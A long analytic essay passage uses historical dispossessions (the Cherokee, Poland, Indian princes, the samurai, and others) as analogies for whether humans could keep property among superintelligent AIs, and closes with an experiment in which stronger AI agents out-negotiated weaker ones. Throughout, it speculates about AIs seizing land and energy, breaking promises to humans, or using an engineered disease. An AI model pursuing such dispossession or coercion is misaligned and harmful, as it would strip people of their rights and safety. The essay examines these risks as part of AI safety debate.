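Unlike horses, many peoples who faced stronger powers could sign treaties. They also owned land, raised armies and understood their opponents well, so their history is a closer test of whether a weaker party can protect itself by bargaining. The removal of the Cherokee from the southeastern United States is an especially useful case because the Cherokee tried nearly everything that people who trust in law and trade would recommend.

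### The Cherokee and the courts

The young United States usually bought Native land instead of seizing it. The federal government had little money and almost no army, and from 1790 a purchase was legally valid only if it was made by public treaty. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, called an Indian war "too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few settlers who intruded on Native land. He thought it would be fairer and cheaper to send troops against the intruders.

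Jefferson also hoped to get most of the land peacefully, through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. As Assadi described the plan to Filan, Native peoples would take up modern farming, which might need only a tenth of their land, and give up the rest in return for ploughs and training. The United States would recognise a border around what they kept.

The United States had urged the Cherokee to adopt American ways, and to a large extent they did. They developed a system of writing, published a newspaper and in 1827 adopted a constitution modelled on the American one. A few became planters and owned slaves. Wishart (1995) found in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* that most Cherokee households produced more food than they needed, contrary to the claim by supporters of removal that the Cherokee had made little economic progress.

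None of this made Cherokee land safer. Georgia claimed the Cherokee territory inside its borders, and prospectors found gold there in 1829. According to the encyclopedia entry *Trail of Tears*, the state made white people living among the Cherokee swear loyalty and created the Georgia Guard to enforce its laws. In May 1830 President Andrew Jackson signed the Indian Removal Act, which let the government offer land west of the Mississippi in exchange for Native land in the east.

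The Cherokee took Georgia to the U.S. Supreme Court, which refused to hear the case in 1831 because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign one. A year later the Court heard a case brought by Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had arrested, and ruled that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The ruling favored the Cherokee, but President Andrew Jackson would not enforce it.

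In December 1835 a minority of the Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all their land in the east for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokee council had not approved the treaty, and the principal chief, John Ross, had not signed it. Yet its preamble, which Access Genealogy reprints, describes the Cherokee as "anxious to make arrangements" to escape the difficulties of living under state law. The US Senate ratified the treaty the next year, which made the seizure legally a sale even though most Cherokee opposed it.

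The army began rounding up the Cherokee in May 1838. *Trails of Tears, Plural*, an article for the National Endowment for the Humanities, reports that about 2,000 Cherokee died of disease in detention camps that summer and another 2,000 to 3,000 died on the way west or soon after they arrived. Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The price of Cherokee removal*, put the deaths considerably below the usual figure of 4,000. They estimate that the largest cost to the Cherokee was land they were not paid for, followed by lost farm output. As a share of a year's income, removal cost the Cherokee more than any major war has cost Americans.

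Assadi argues that AIs would be less likely to rob people if both lived under the same law. The Cherokee had adopted laws similar to those of the United States and used American courts, but they weren't citizens, and Georgia didn't let them testify against white people. Someone who agrees with Assadi could say that the Cherokee never really belonged to the same legal system. But it was the stronger party that excluded them, and it could have done the same to any group too weak to object.

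### Who gained from removal

*The case for AI property rights* argues that removal was against the US government's own interests. After Jackson broke the government's agreements, other Native nations had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars that followed were worse. If this is right, a stronger party that understood its own interests would have kept to Jefferson's plan, and the Cherokee case is weak evidence of what a rational AI would do.

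Federal accounts give this argument some support. *The Ethnic Cleansing of Native Americans* (Treuer, 2020), a review of Claudio Saunt's book *Unworthy Republic*, reports that the government spent $75 million on removing Native peoples from the east and earned nearly $80 million by selling their land in the 1830s. Both figures cover all the peoples it removed. Another review, *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, reports that the government originally budgeted only $500,000. In 1836 removal took up 40 percent of federal spending. Removal cost about 150 times the original budget, but land sales roughly covered the expense.

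Private citizens gained much more. In the 1840s the land produced 160 million pounds of cotton, 16 percent of the national crop. Slaveholders and their investors in New York took most of the profit. By the end of the 1830s, nearly a quarter of the enslaved people in Alabama were working on land that had recently belonged to the Creek, another Native nation.

Georgia gave away Cherokee land in a lottery in 1832. Bleakley and Ferrie (2015) compared winners with other men who had been eligible, and found that the winners were on average $748 richer in 1850. The land itself had been worth between $464 and $716 in 1850 dollars. Winners could sell their plots at once without ever visiting them. According to Bleakley and Ferrie, Georgia couldn't evict the Cherokee until 1838, so for six years people could trade land where the Cherokee still lived. Anyone who held a title to this land would lose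 money if the Cherokee stayed.

We have to judge Assadi's claim by comparing removal with Jefferson's plan, not with leaving the land alone. Much of the cotton would have grown under that plan too, since the United States would have had most of the land. Removal added only the rest, at great expense, so Assadi may well be right that the country as a whole lost by it.

But the people who pressed for removal didn't pay for most of it. Gregg and Wishart calculate that American taxpayers bore about 44 percent of its total social cost, while the free land went to Georgians. A policy that is bad for a country can still make sense for the people who get it adopted. A single AI with consistent goals might avoid such a policy because it would bear the whole cost, but a group of AIs could divide costs and gains as unevenly as Americans did.

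Jefferson's plan is also a discouraging standard. It was the better of the two policies, yet a people that cooperated fully would still have lost around nine tenths of its land. Assadi told Filan that the plan was economically rational but didn't claim that it was just.

Removal did not make white Americans noticeably less confident in their own property, which is some evidence against Assadi's expectation that the fear of being next will restrain AIs. Planters borrowed heavily to invest in the Native land the government had seized, and in 1840 the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought that people loved property more keenly in the United States than anywhere else. White owners were reassured because race clearly separated them from the victims, and the difference between AIs and humans might reassure AIs that own property in the same way.

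Much of the seizure of Native land looked like ordinary business. Treuer describes how the government let banks and other lenders force Native owners into sales and forfeitures. Jefferson had earlier suggested luring Native people into debt so that they would have to sell land. Saunt told the history blog Process that Creek families refused to sell, appealed to officials and to Jackson himself, and finally took up arms. They still lost hundreds of thousands of acres.

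### When the stronger side buys

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why the United States bought land from Native American tribes at some times and fought them for it at others. They treat each dispute as a choice between fighting and negotiating. According to The American Conservative, violence becomes more likely in their model when fighting gets easier, for example because one side has better weapons, and negotiation becomes more likely when negotiating gets easier, for example because other tribes recognise a tribe's right to its land.

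Suppose a valley is worth 100 units to whoever holds it. Settlers think they have a 90 percent chance of winning a war for it and would lose 30 units in the fighting. They expect to gain 60 units from a war, so they would rather buy the valley at any price below 40. The nation that owns the valley thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning and would lose 20 units in the fighting. It expects to end up with 30 units from a war, so it would rather sell at any price above 30.

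| Situation | Most the settlers would pay | Least the nation would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settlers pay for the whole war | 40 | 30 | Sale |
| Taxpayers elsewhere pay 25 of the 30 units | 15 | 30 | War |
| Better weapons reduce the settlers' cost to 10 | 20 | 30 | War |
| Better weapons reduce the cost to 10, and the nation knows it has only a 10 percent chance | 20 | almost nothing | Sale |

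Even when taxpayers elsewhere pay for most of the war, the country as a whole would gain 65 units by buying at a price of 35, compared with 60 by fighting. But the settlers expect to gain 85 units from a war, because they pay only 5 units of its cost.

Peace returns once the nation realises how weak it is, but the nation then has to sell for 20 units or less. A stronger party may therefore keep buying what it wants from a weaker one long after the weaker one has lost nearly all its bargaining power.

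#### Treaties and battles

Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles. According to TOTM's *Raid or Trade?*, a law and economics blog's summary of their paper, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a newspaper column that puts the change slightly later. According to the column, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and the number of battles soared after the Civil War.

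The column's explanation is that settlers at first had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, so they had good reason to look for a peaceful solution. The standing army created during the Mexican War of the 1840s shifted the cost of fighting to taxpayers. It also gave some officers a reason to want war, because battles brought them promotion and glory.

The timing fits the model, but other things changed too. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and railways brought settlers into the lands of the Plains nations. Congress also ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented having no say in the treaties. The government kept acquiring land through statutes and presidential orders, so the lack of later treaties doesn't mean all negotiation had ended.

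A more serious problem is that a treaty signed under threat counts as a trade. The Treaty of New Echota is included in the number of treaties, but the round-up of the Cherokee doesn't count as a battle. By this measure the 1830s look fairly peaceful, although the United States forced most of the Native population out of the southeast in those years.

The terms of the treaties are better evidence of bargaining power. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed the wording of land agreements from 1784 to 1911 and found that it became harsher over the nineteenth century. Native nations were also more likely to lose land in a given decade if settlers already lived in a neighbouring county. More settlers meant more demand for land, which could have raised its price if the owners had been able to refuse to sell.

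#### California and Michigan

A government that makes a fair agreement may be unable or unwilling to keep it. In 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California signed treaties in which they gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California said that miners would move onto the reserved land as soon as doing so was profitable, and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". An AI that made an agreement with people might likewise be unable or unwilling to restrain other AIs.

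Native people fared better in Michigan. The government encouraged them to move west in the 1830s, but only 651 of about 8,000 went. By 1850 around 6,000 were living in the state, some on reservations and some on land they had bought at public sales with money saved from treaty payments. This supports Assadi's view that a weaker people can be safer if it owns property under the stronger party's law. But Michigan's soil and climate also made its land less attractive to settlers than Georgia's. Superintelligences that wanted sunlight or energy might find few places unattractive enough to leave to people.

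### Why Mexico's nobles kept more than the Tasmanians

Assadi thinks total seizure is rare in history, and considers Tasmania the most plausible case of it serving the conquerors' interests. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its technologies. Some anthropologists think the Tasmanians could no longer make fire, though others dispute this. After British colonists arrived in 1803, they and the Tasmanians fought a scattered war that was worst in the late 1820s. The colonial government then moved most of the surviving Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where many died. The Tasmanians have descendants today, mostly through women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

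Assadi attributes the outcome to the enormous gap in technology and to the Tasmanians' lack of a government with which the British could negotiate. The lack of a government can't be the whole explanation, because in the early 1830s the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded many of the survivors to come with him, partly by making promises. The colonists also had little economic reason to want a lasting agreement, since they wanted the island's grassland for sheep and had convicts to do the work. In Mohseni's terms, the colonists were almost completely independent of the Tasmanians.

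Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with only about 500 soldiers, and couldn't have taken the Aztec capital without Native allies. The most important was Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. It fought Cortés briefly and then supplied him with thousands of soldiers. In return, Spain let Tlaxcala keep its own council and much of its land, and allowed its nobles to carry arms and ride horses.

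Some members of the defeated Aztec royal family received estates and joined the Spanish nobility. Assadi told Filan that this made the country easier to run, because people already accepted the family's authority. Britain later left many of India's princes in place for similar reasons.

Such rewards went to those whose help was hardest to replace. Most people in Mexico had to pay tribute and do forced labour, and epidemics killed a large majority of the population within a century. Even Tlaxcala later had to pay tribute, despite the help it had given. A superintelligence that needed help to control people might likewise reward a few human leaders, but this would do little for everyone else. The leaders would also become less useful as the AI learned to manage without them.

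Assadi also tells a story about the Mongols in China, who considered killing the people they had conquered and turning the farmland into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. Here the conquerors did compare keeping a population with replacing it, and the farmers survived because their crops were worth more than pasture. Yelü's argument would have failed if the Mongols had owned machines that could farm the land better than the farmers did.

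### The Great Lakes between France and Britain

Unlike the Cherokee, who faced a single dominant power, Great Lakes nations such as the Odawa, Ojibwe, Potawatomi and Miami lived between two rivals, Britain and France. By the 1750s the British colonies had more than a million inhabitants and French Canada had fewer than 100,000. The French depended on Native hunters for furs and on Native warriors for defence, so they gave presents every year, helped settle disputes and took little land. If the French became less generous, a nation could take its furs to British traders, whose goods were often cheaper.

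The historian Richard White called this world a "middle ground", where neither Europeans nor Native peoples could get what they wanted by force alone. It is a good example of a party with less wealth and fewer weapons doing well for a long time. But leaving one European power to deal with another was never entirely safe. In the late 1740s the Miami leader Memeskia moved his people to Pickawillany, in what is now Ohio, to trade with the British. In 1752 Odawa and Ojibwe allies of the French destroyed the town and killed him, and the British colonies did nothing to save it.

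Britain conquered Canada in 1760. Its commander, Jeffery Amherst, saw no further need to buy the friendship of Native nations, so he gave them fewer presents and less gunpowder. In 1763 the Odawa leader Pontiac and many others rebelled and captured most of the British forts in the region. Britain went back to giving presents, and a royal proclamation temporarily closed the land west of the Appalachians to settlers. The next year, 24 nations agreed with Britain at Niagara that only the Crown could buy their land. The nations could no longer threaten to change sides, but they could still make a war expensive, and this won back some of what they had lost.

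They had a second chance when the United States became independent, because Britain wanted allies against it. In 1791 an alliance of Native nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle. Britain supplied weapons but would risk little more. After an American army defeated the alliance in 1794, the garrison of a nearby British fort shut its gates to the retreating warriors. At peace talks in 1814, Britain asked for a Native territory between Canada and the United States but gave up when the Americans refused. Once the two countries no longer expected to fight each other, neither needed Native allies. The United States acquired most of the remaining Native land south of the lakes within a few decades.

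The nations' influence therefore depended on how much the rivals needed them, and it could vanish within a few years. They lost it in 1760 and 1815 because the rivals had settled their conflict, not because the nations' warriors had become worse at fighting.

### Poland and its three neighbours

Poland lay between three rival powers and did far worse. In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that Russia would gain too much. Frederick II of Prussia favoured avoiding a larger war by having Russia limit its demands on the Ottomans and all three powers take land from Poland. Because all three gained land, none got far ahead of the others. Poland lost almost a third of its territory in 1772, and its parliament approved the loss while foreign troops stood in Warsaw.

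Poland then tried to become stronger. It made a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790, and in 1791 adopted a constitution that ended the right of a single member of parliament to block any law. Russia invaded in 1792 to stop the reforms. Prussia refused to help its ally and joined Russia in taking more Polish land in 1793. After an uprising failed in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795, and Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

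A people or state that is growing weaker relative to its neighbours may need to reform quickly, but the attempt can provoke an attack. Humans who tried to regain leverage over superintelligences would face the same danger.

The three neighbours preserved the balance of power among themselves at Poland's expense. Poland's size made this possible, because there was enough land to compensate each of them. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to do roughly the same to humanity.

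Poland differed from the Great Lakes mainly in what the weaker party had to offer. France and Britain wanted furs and military help, which they could get only if the Native nations cooperated, and they couldn't divide an alliance as they could a province. Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted land and taxpayers, which they could take by force and divide among themselves. Rivalry among AIs could help people for a while if the AIs mainly want human skills or support, but if they mainly want land and energy, people are in a position more like Poland's.

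### How often states disappear

Individual cases can support almost any view of what strong states do, so it helps to count. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted state deaths among roughly 200 states between 1816 and 2000. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About a quarter of the states died violently, nearly all before the end of the Second World War.

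Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to lose their independence. This counts against the theory that rivals protect small neighbours to keep each other out. Even if both rivals would prefer the buffer to survive, neither can be sure that the other won't seize it, so each has a reason to seize it first.

Some buffer states survive. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies, and in 1896 the two empires agreed to keep their troops out of its central region. It stayed independent but gave up large territories to both. Fazal's finding is about averages, so it doesn't rule out such arrangements among AIs, but it suggests that a position between rivals is more dangerous than most unless something restrains the rivals.

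Weak states have apparently had some protection since 1945. It has become very rare for a state to be destroyed by force, and many small countries have lived for decades beside neighbours that could overrun them. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States has promoted and sometimes enforced. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. The period since 1945 is probably the most encouraging historical evidence, because it shows that strong parties can maintain a rule protecting weak ones for a long time.

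How encouraging the rule against conquest is depends on why it has lasted. Nuclear weapons have made large wars more dangerous, and nationalism has made conquered populations harder to govern. Modern wealth also depends more on skilled people and less on land, so conquest brings in less than it used to. A superintelligence that didn't need skilled people and could easily control a population would lack two of these reasons for restraint.

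The norm has limits even among humans. Strong states have often replaced a weaker country's government instead of annexing it, so the country survives by Fazal's definition but has much less influence. Russia tried to annex large parts of Ukraine after invading it in 2022. The norm also protects only recognised states. Fazal's count leaves out peoples such as the Cherokee, whom European governments never treated as states, so it probably understates how often stronger powers have destroyed weaker societies.

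### Disease, selection and human conquerors

People debating AI tend to cite famous conquests in which a few Europeans defeated large societies. They less often mention peaceful relations that lasted for generations, which are less dramatic. On the other hand, some peoples disappeared before anyone wrote about them. The cases in this section are also selected, so they can show how a weak party gains or loses its position, but not how likely each outcome is.

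The conquest of the Americas is also an imperfect guide because it depended partly on epidemics. Smallpox and other diseases killed far more people than European soldiers did, and often reached a society before or during the fighting. The conquest may therefore be weaker evidence of the power of better technology than it seems. Still, AIs would not catch human diseases, so a hostile AI could use an engineered one without endangering itself.

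The most important limitation of these cases is that both sides were human. The Cherokee could write their own constitution and argue in American courts because they were as intelligent as Americans. Native generals could defeat an American army. Even the Tasmanians, whose technology was far behind, could have learned anything the colonists knew. If peoples with equal natural ability often failed to keep their land, parties with much less ability would presumably find it harder.

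Human conquerors also shared needs and feelings with the people they conquered. They needed them as guides, interpreters, workers and soldiers, and sometimes married into their societies. Some could be ashamed of what their governments did. Worcester went to prison in Georgia for living among the Cherokee without the state's permission, and the treaty of 1835 set off a national debate, according to NEH. An AI might have none of these reasons for restraint.

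A superintelligence might also lack some of the motives that made conquest worse, such as racism and hatred. Racism made white Americans treat even prosperous Cherokee farmers as outsiders, and Assadi suspects that fighting Native people left Jackson with a dislike of them that went beyond self-interest. But even without hatred, the sheep farmers in Tasmania and the cotton planters in Alabama had reason to displace the people living there, because they wanted the land and didn't need its inhabitants to use it.

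## Elites who kept their rights after losing their function

The peoples in the previous section lost their land to conquerors. Someone who hopes to live as a rentier among AIs imagines a milder future. The closest human parallels are elites who gave up power or stopped being useful in their own country, and then had to rely on others to keep paying them or respect their property.

### India's princes

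When British rule ended in August 1947, more than 550 princes still governed parts of India. Their states made up 48 percent of the new country's area and 28 percent of its population. Each prince was legally free to join India, join Pakistan or declare independence. India at first asked to control only defence, foreign affairs and communications, and promised not to interfere in anything else. Within about two years, nearly all the princes had handed over the rest of their powers.

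In return the princes received a yearly tax-free payment, the privy purse. Vallabhbhai Patel, the deputy prime minister, explained the formula in an October 1949 speech recorded in the Constituent Assembly of India's *Constituent Assembly Debates*. A prince got 15 percent of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's average annual revenue, 10 percent of the next 400,000 and 7.5 percent of the rest, up to a limit of 1 million rupees. For example, a prince whose state had a revenue of 2 million rupees got 167,500. Some rulers of major states got more than the limit, but only for life. According to The Indian Panorama's *Who betrayed Sardar Patel?*, the purses ranged from 4.3 million rupees for the Nizam of Hyderabad to 192 rupees for the ruler of Katodia.

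The bargain cost India little. Patel said that the princes had been spending more than 200 million rupees a year on themselves and their families, and that the purses would come to about 45 million. Time later put the figure at 56 million, less than one rupee for each of the 88 million subjects India gained. The states' treasuries also held 770 million rupees in cash, according to an official quoted in the Supreme Court of India's *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993). That would have paid for the purses for more than a decade.

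Patel told the assembly that the rulers' "capacity for mischief and trouble" had been far greater than people now remembered, and that failing to pay them would be "a breach of faith". The assembly wrote the guarantee of payment into the constitution.

Patel also said that nothing had compelled the princes to merge their states with India. Hyderabad, the most populous of the states, is an exception. The Nizam tried to stay independent, and in September 1948 the Indian army invaded and defeated his forces within a week. Yet he kept his title and received the largest purse of any prince. India no longer had to buy his consent, so it probably rewarded him to make the territory easier to govern, as Spain had done with Aztec nobles.

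#### How the guarantee ended

By the late 1960s the princes' states and armies were gone, and many politicians resented the payments. In 1967 a critic in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, called them "blood money". Several princes backed opponents of the ruling Congress party in that year's election, and soon afterwards the party's leaders called for an end to the princes' privileges. The princes' remaining influence therefore gave the government another reason to act against them.

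In September 1970 the lower house passed a constitutional amendment to abolish the purses, but the upper house fell less than one vote short of the necessary two-thirds majority. A few hours later the President signed an order withdrawing recognition from every prince, which would have stopped the payments anyway. The government argued that the purses were political pensions, which it could end when its policy changed.

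The Supreme Court struck down the order that December by nine votes to two. Shah (1970), in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, wrote for seven of the judges that the President had a duty to maintain the constitution's arrangements and no power to destroy them. The chief justice added that a privy purse was property.

This victory protected the princes for only a year. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an early election, won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house, and in December 1971 got the amendment through both houses. The amendment gave the princes no compensation. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that a moral obligation to the princes was not a legal one.

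The official reasons in the Government of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) describe the purses and privileges as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". This resembles the rule against useless owners that Filan thought AIs might adopt. A. P. Jain, a member of Gandhi's party, gave a franker explanation in the upper house's debate, recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971). He said that India had made these concessions to persuade the princes to join, and that they had since become irrelevant. Another member cited the legal doctrine that a treaty need not bind its parties once circumstances have changed radically. The most important change was that the princes could no longer refuse to join, which made this an almost pure case of the commitment problem.

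The government didn't need the money. The purses had shrunk to about 40 million rupees a year, roughly a thousandth of what the central government spent, and prices had more than doubled since 1949. India broke its promise when keeping it was cheaper than ever. This counts against the hope that superintelligences would support people just because doing so would take little of their wealth. But abolishing the purses was popular because it stood for equality, and AIs might have no voters to please.

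Leaving inflation aside, a prince who was paid from 1949 to 1971 received about two thirds of the value of the permanent purse India had promised him. This assumes 5 percent interest, at which 100 rupees a year is worth 2,000 rupees at the start if paid forever and about 1,320 if paid for 22 years. The prince's great-grandchildren received nothing, and people who needed AIs to keep a promise for centuries would be in a position more like theirs than his.

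The princes also kept their private property and the same rights as other citizens. Madhavrao Scindia of Gwalior, who brought the 1970 case, later became a minister in a Congress government. But Jain told the upper house that only about 25 or 30 of the princes were very rich, and asked the government to help the poorer ones.

### Japan's samurai

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors, but after more than two centuries of peace, those who had work were mostly officials. Their lords paid them stipends in rice. In 1868 a group of mostly low-ranking samurai overthrew the old regime, and in 1871 their new government abolished the lords' domains and took over the stipends.

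Unlike the Indian purses, the samurai stipends were a heavy burden on the state. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, reports that stipends for about 400,000 households, nearly 5 percent of the population, took up more than 30 percent of state spending. The government wanted that money for industry and a modern army. After it introduced conscription in 1873, it could train commoners to do the samurai's original job.

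The government ended the stipends in stages, as Sakeda and Akita describe in *The Samurai Disestablished*. It first cut the stipends of samurai who had fought on the losing side, in some cases almost to subsistence. One such family, the Abei, had its stipend cut from 65 koku of rice to 16 (a koku is about 180 litres). In late 1873 the government began to tax stipends, and offered samurai with small ones a lump sum worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. Nearly 95,000 accepted within three years. In 1876 the government forced the rest to exchange their stipends for bonds.

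Samurai with stipends of 1,000 yen or more received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income, which paid 5 percent interest, so their yearly income fell by 62.5 to 75 percent. The best terms, fourteen years' income at 7 percent, replaced 98 percent of a stipend but went to people whose stipends were already small. Yamada finds that the interest was too little for most households to live on.

Inflation then reduced the bonds' value further, because they paid a fixed number of yen and the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880. Even on the best terms, a family whose stipend had already fallen from 65 koku to 16 would have had an income worth only about 8 koku by 1880. Many samurai also lost their bonds through speculation, because they had little experience of markets.

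#### Why most samurai did not revolt

Four major revolts broke out within a year of the compulsory exchange. In the largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai fought the government and lost to a largely conscript army. The samurai had been the state's main source of trained soldiers until 1873. The government ended their stipends only after it had a replacement, when refusing to serve would have achieved little.

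Most samurai stayed out of the revolts. Yamada attributes this to the government finding new positions for those most able to lead resistance. The former lords received pensions and noble titles. About 30 percent of former samurai got jobs in the new state, where they at first held nearly 80 percent of public posts. Many others became teachers. The government also lent samurai money to start businesses, though only 46 percent of 342 such projects clearly succeeded financially.

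Some samurai wanted to give up their stipends. In 1874 Abei Iwane, who later became vice-president of Japan's House of Representatives, complained to his governor that local officials were preventing him from giving up his. He considered it unfair for commoners to support samurai who did nothing. But only 10 to 20 percent of the samurai in his area were willing to give up theirs.

The samurai could become administrators and teachers because they were better educated than most Japanese and the new state badly needed both. People whose work was no longer valuable to superintelligences would have no such jobs to take, so AIs that stopped paying them would have to offer them something else or be ready to defeat them.

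### Britain's landowners

Britain's landed aristocracy relied on property rather than a promised payment, and lost its position much more slowly. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the country's land and dominated its politics. Railways and steamships then brought in cheap grain from North America. The price of wheat fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell by about a quarter.

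Taxes reduced the largest fortunes further. Death duties on the biggest estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. An estate that didn't grow and was taxed at 40 percent at each of three deaths would have shrunk to about 22 percent of its original value. Many families avoided part of the tax by giving land to their heirs early. The highest rates applied only to very large estates, so ordinary homeowners had little reason to fear for their own property.

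The aristocracy also had a veto through the House of Lords, which could block any law. In 1909 the Lords used it to reject a budget that included new taxes on land. The Liberal government stayed in office after two elections, and the king agreed to appoint enough new lords to outvote the existing ones if necessary. Under this threat, the Lords passed the Parliament Act of 1911 by 131 votes to 114. The act ended their power to block budgets and let them delay most other laws for only about two years. The veto had protected landowners until they used it against something the elected government cared about enough to take the veto away. A human veto over AIs might be similarly fragile if the AIs had a way to abolish it.

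Even so, many aristocratic families are still rich. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry owned about 30 percent of England. The Grosvenor family, which acquired fields on the edge of London through a marriage in 1677, still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, now among the most expensive districts in the world. Other families married into industrial or banking fortunes, or moved their money into shares. Families that depended on wheat land often had to sell it.

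The landowners who did best owned something that was in demand in the new economy. Owners of land or energy might do well in an AI economy for the same reason, if the law still protected them.

### Retirees

Retirees are the most familiar example of people who live without working, and nobody expects workers to rob them. Assadi told AXRP that he didn't want to rely too heavily on this comparison, because people have special norms about the old. He suggested that AIs might want to retire too, but called the idea speculative.

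Retirees live partly on their own savings and partly on public pensions, which usually come from taxes on current workers. A public pension resembles the privy purses that India paid its former princes, but it can have even weaker legal protection. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. Yet Social Security has paid monthly benefits since 1940, while India's Parliament abolished the purses a year after a court had called them property. The number of people who wanted the government to keep its promise evidently mattered more than the promise's legal form.

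Votes partly explain why retirees keep their pensions. About three quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. But the Soviet Union paid pensions without competitive elections, and China does too. China's pensions still depend partly on influence, since retired urban employees typically receive more than ten times as much as elderly farmers.

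Family ties also give workers a reason to keep funding pensions. If pensions stopped, many workers would have to support their own parents, so part of what they pay in tax saves them that expense.

Workers also expect to retire themselves. Suppose everyone works for 40 years and is then retired for 20, so that there are two workers for each retiree. Each worker pays $10,000 a year, and each retiree receives $20,000. Leaving out interest and growth, a new worker will pay $400,000 and get $400,000 back, and so gains nothing by ending the scheme. Someone five years from retirement has only $50,000 left to pay and still expects the full $400,000. Every worker except the newest therefore does better if the scheme continues. (With interest, it would be a bad deal for the youngest workers but still a good one for the older ones.)

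An AI that never retired would pay $10,000 every year and get nothing back. Human votes would count only if the AI obeyed elected governments. The example of retirees therefore supports Assadi's argument about the fear of being next, but it doesn't show that AIs would have that fear. Even among humans, retirees are not fully protected. Greece repeatedly cut pensions during its debt crisis after 2010, although pensioners could vote and had working children.

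### How well the promises held

| Group | Who enforced the promise | What the group could still withhold | How long it lasted | What became of its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's princes | Courts, until Parliament changed the constitution | Political support in some regions | About 22 years | Ordinary citizens, some still rich |
| Japan's samurai | The government that owed the money | Administrative skill | Five years after the state took over the stipends | Ordinary citizens, many of them poor |
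| Britain's landowners | Courts, and the landowners' own veto until 1911 | Little after 1911 | Their property is still secure, though heavily taxed at times | Ordinary citizens, some very rich |
| Retirees | Elected governments, in democracies | Votes | Since 1940 for Social Security's monthly benefits | Full citizens throughout |

Property that elites owned outright generally lasted longer than payments they had been promised. The princes kept palaces after losing their privy purses, and some British families still own land their ancestors held centuries ago. A government can end a payment by doing nothing, but it has to send someone to seize an estate. The samurai's bonds were a weaker kind of property because their value depended on the government that had issued them and on the price of rice.

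No court or constitution protected a promise for long once a determined government turned against it. The princes had the strongest legal guarantee and lost everything it covered. Retirees have an advantage because they are numerous and almost everyone hopes to become one. Humans among superintelligences might be numerous too, but few AIs would expect to become human.

These are also relatively gentle cases. When China's Communists redistributed land around 1950, they took it from landlords without compensation and killed at least hundreds of thousands of them, even though the landlords belonged to the same species and nation as the Communists.

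Such groups fared well, when they did, largely because they lived among other humans. The samurai who abolished the stipends had relatives and old colleagues who depended on that income. British aristocrats could marry into the families that were replacing them. Anyone who lost an income could look for work that other people needed.

An Indian prince who lost his privy purse became an ordinary citizen, with the same police, courts and vote as more than 500 million others. He didn't have to bargain for these, because the others wanted them for themselves. If humans lost their special rights among AIs, they would have only the protections that AIs wanted for each other. Those might include a reliable supply of electricity and a ban on tampering with someone's code, but AIs themselves wouldn't need farmland or breathable air.

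## Experiments with AI agents of unequal ability

In all these historical cases, both sides were human and had about the same natural ability. AI models now negotiate well enough that researchers can test the effects of unequal ability directly, by pairing stronger models with weaker ones or with people. The gaps in ability are much smaller than the one between a human and a superintelligence, but researchers can still measure how much a weaker negotiator loses and whether anyone notices.

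### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee spent a few minutes telling Anthropic's model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to swap the goods.

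Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Nobody knew about this difference until the end. Because the models were assigned at random, the results are good evidence of what a better agent is worth.

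For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one market an Opus agent sold a broken bike for $65, and in another a Haiku agent sold it to the same person for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. In the real market the average person took part in five or six deals, so these price differences would add up to roughly $14 per person.

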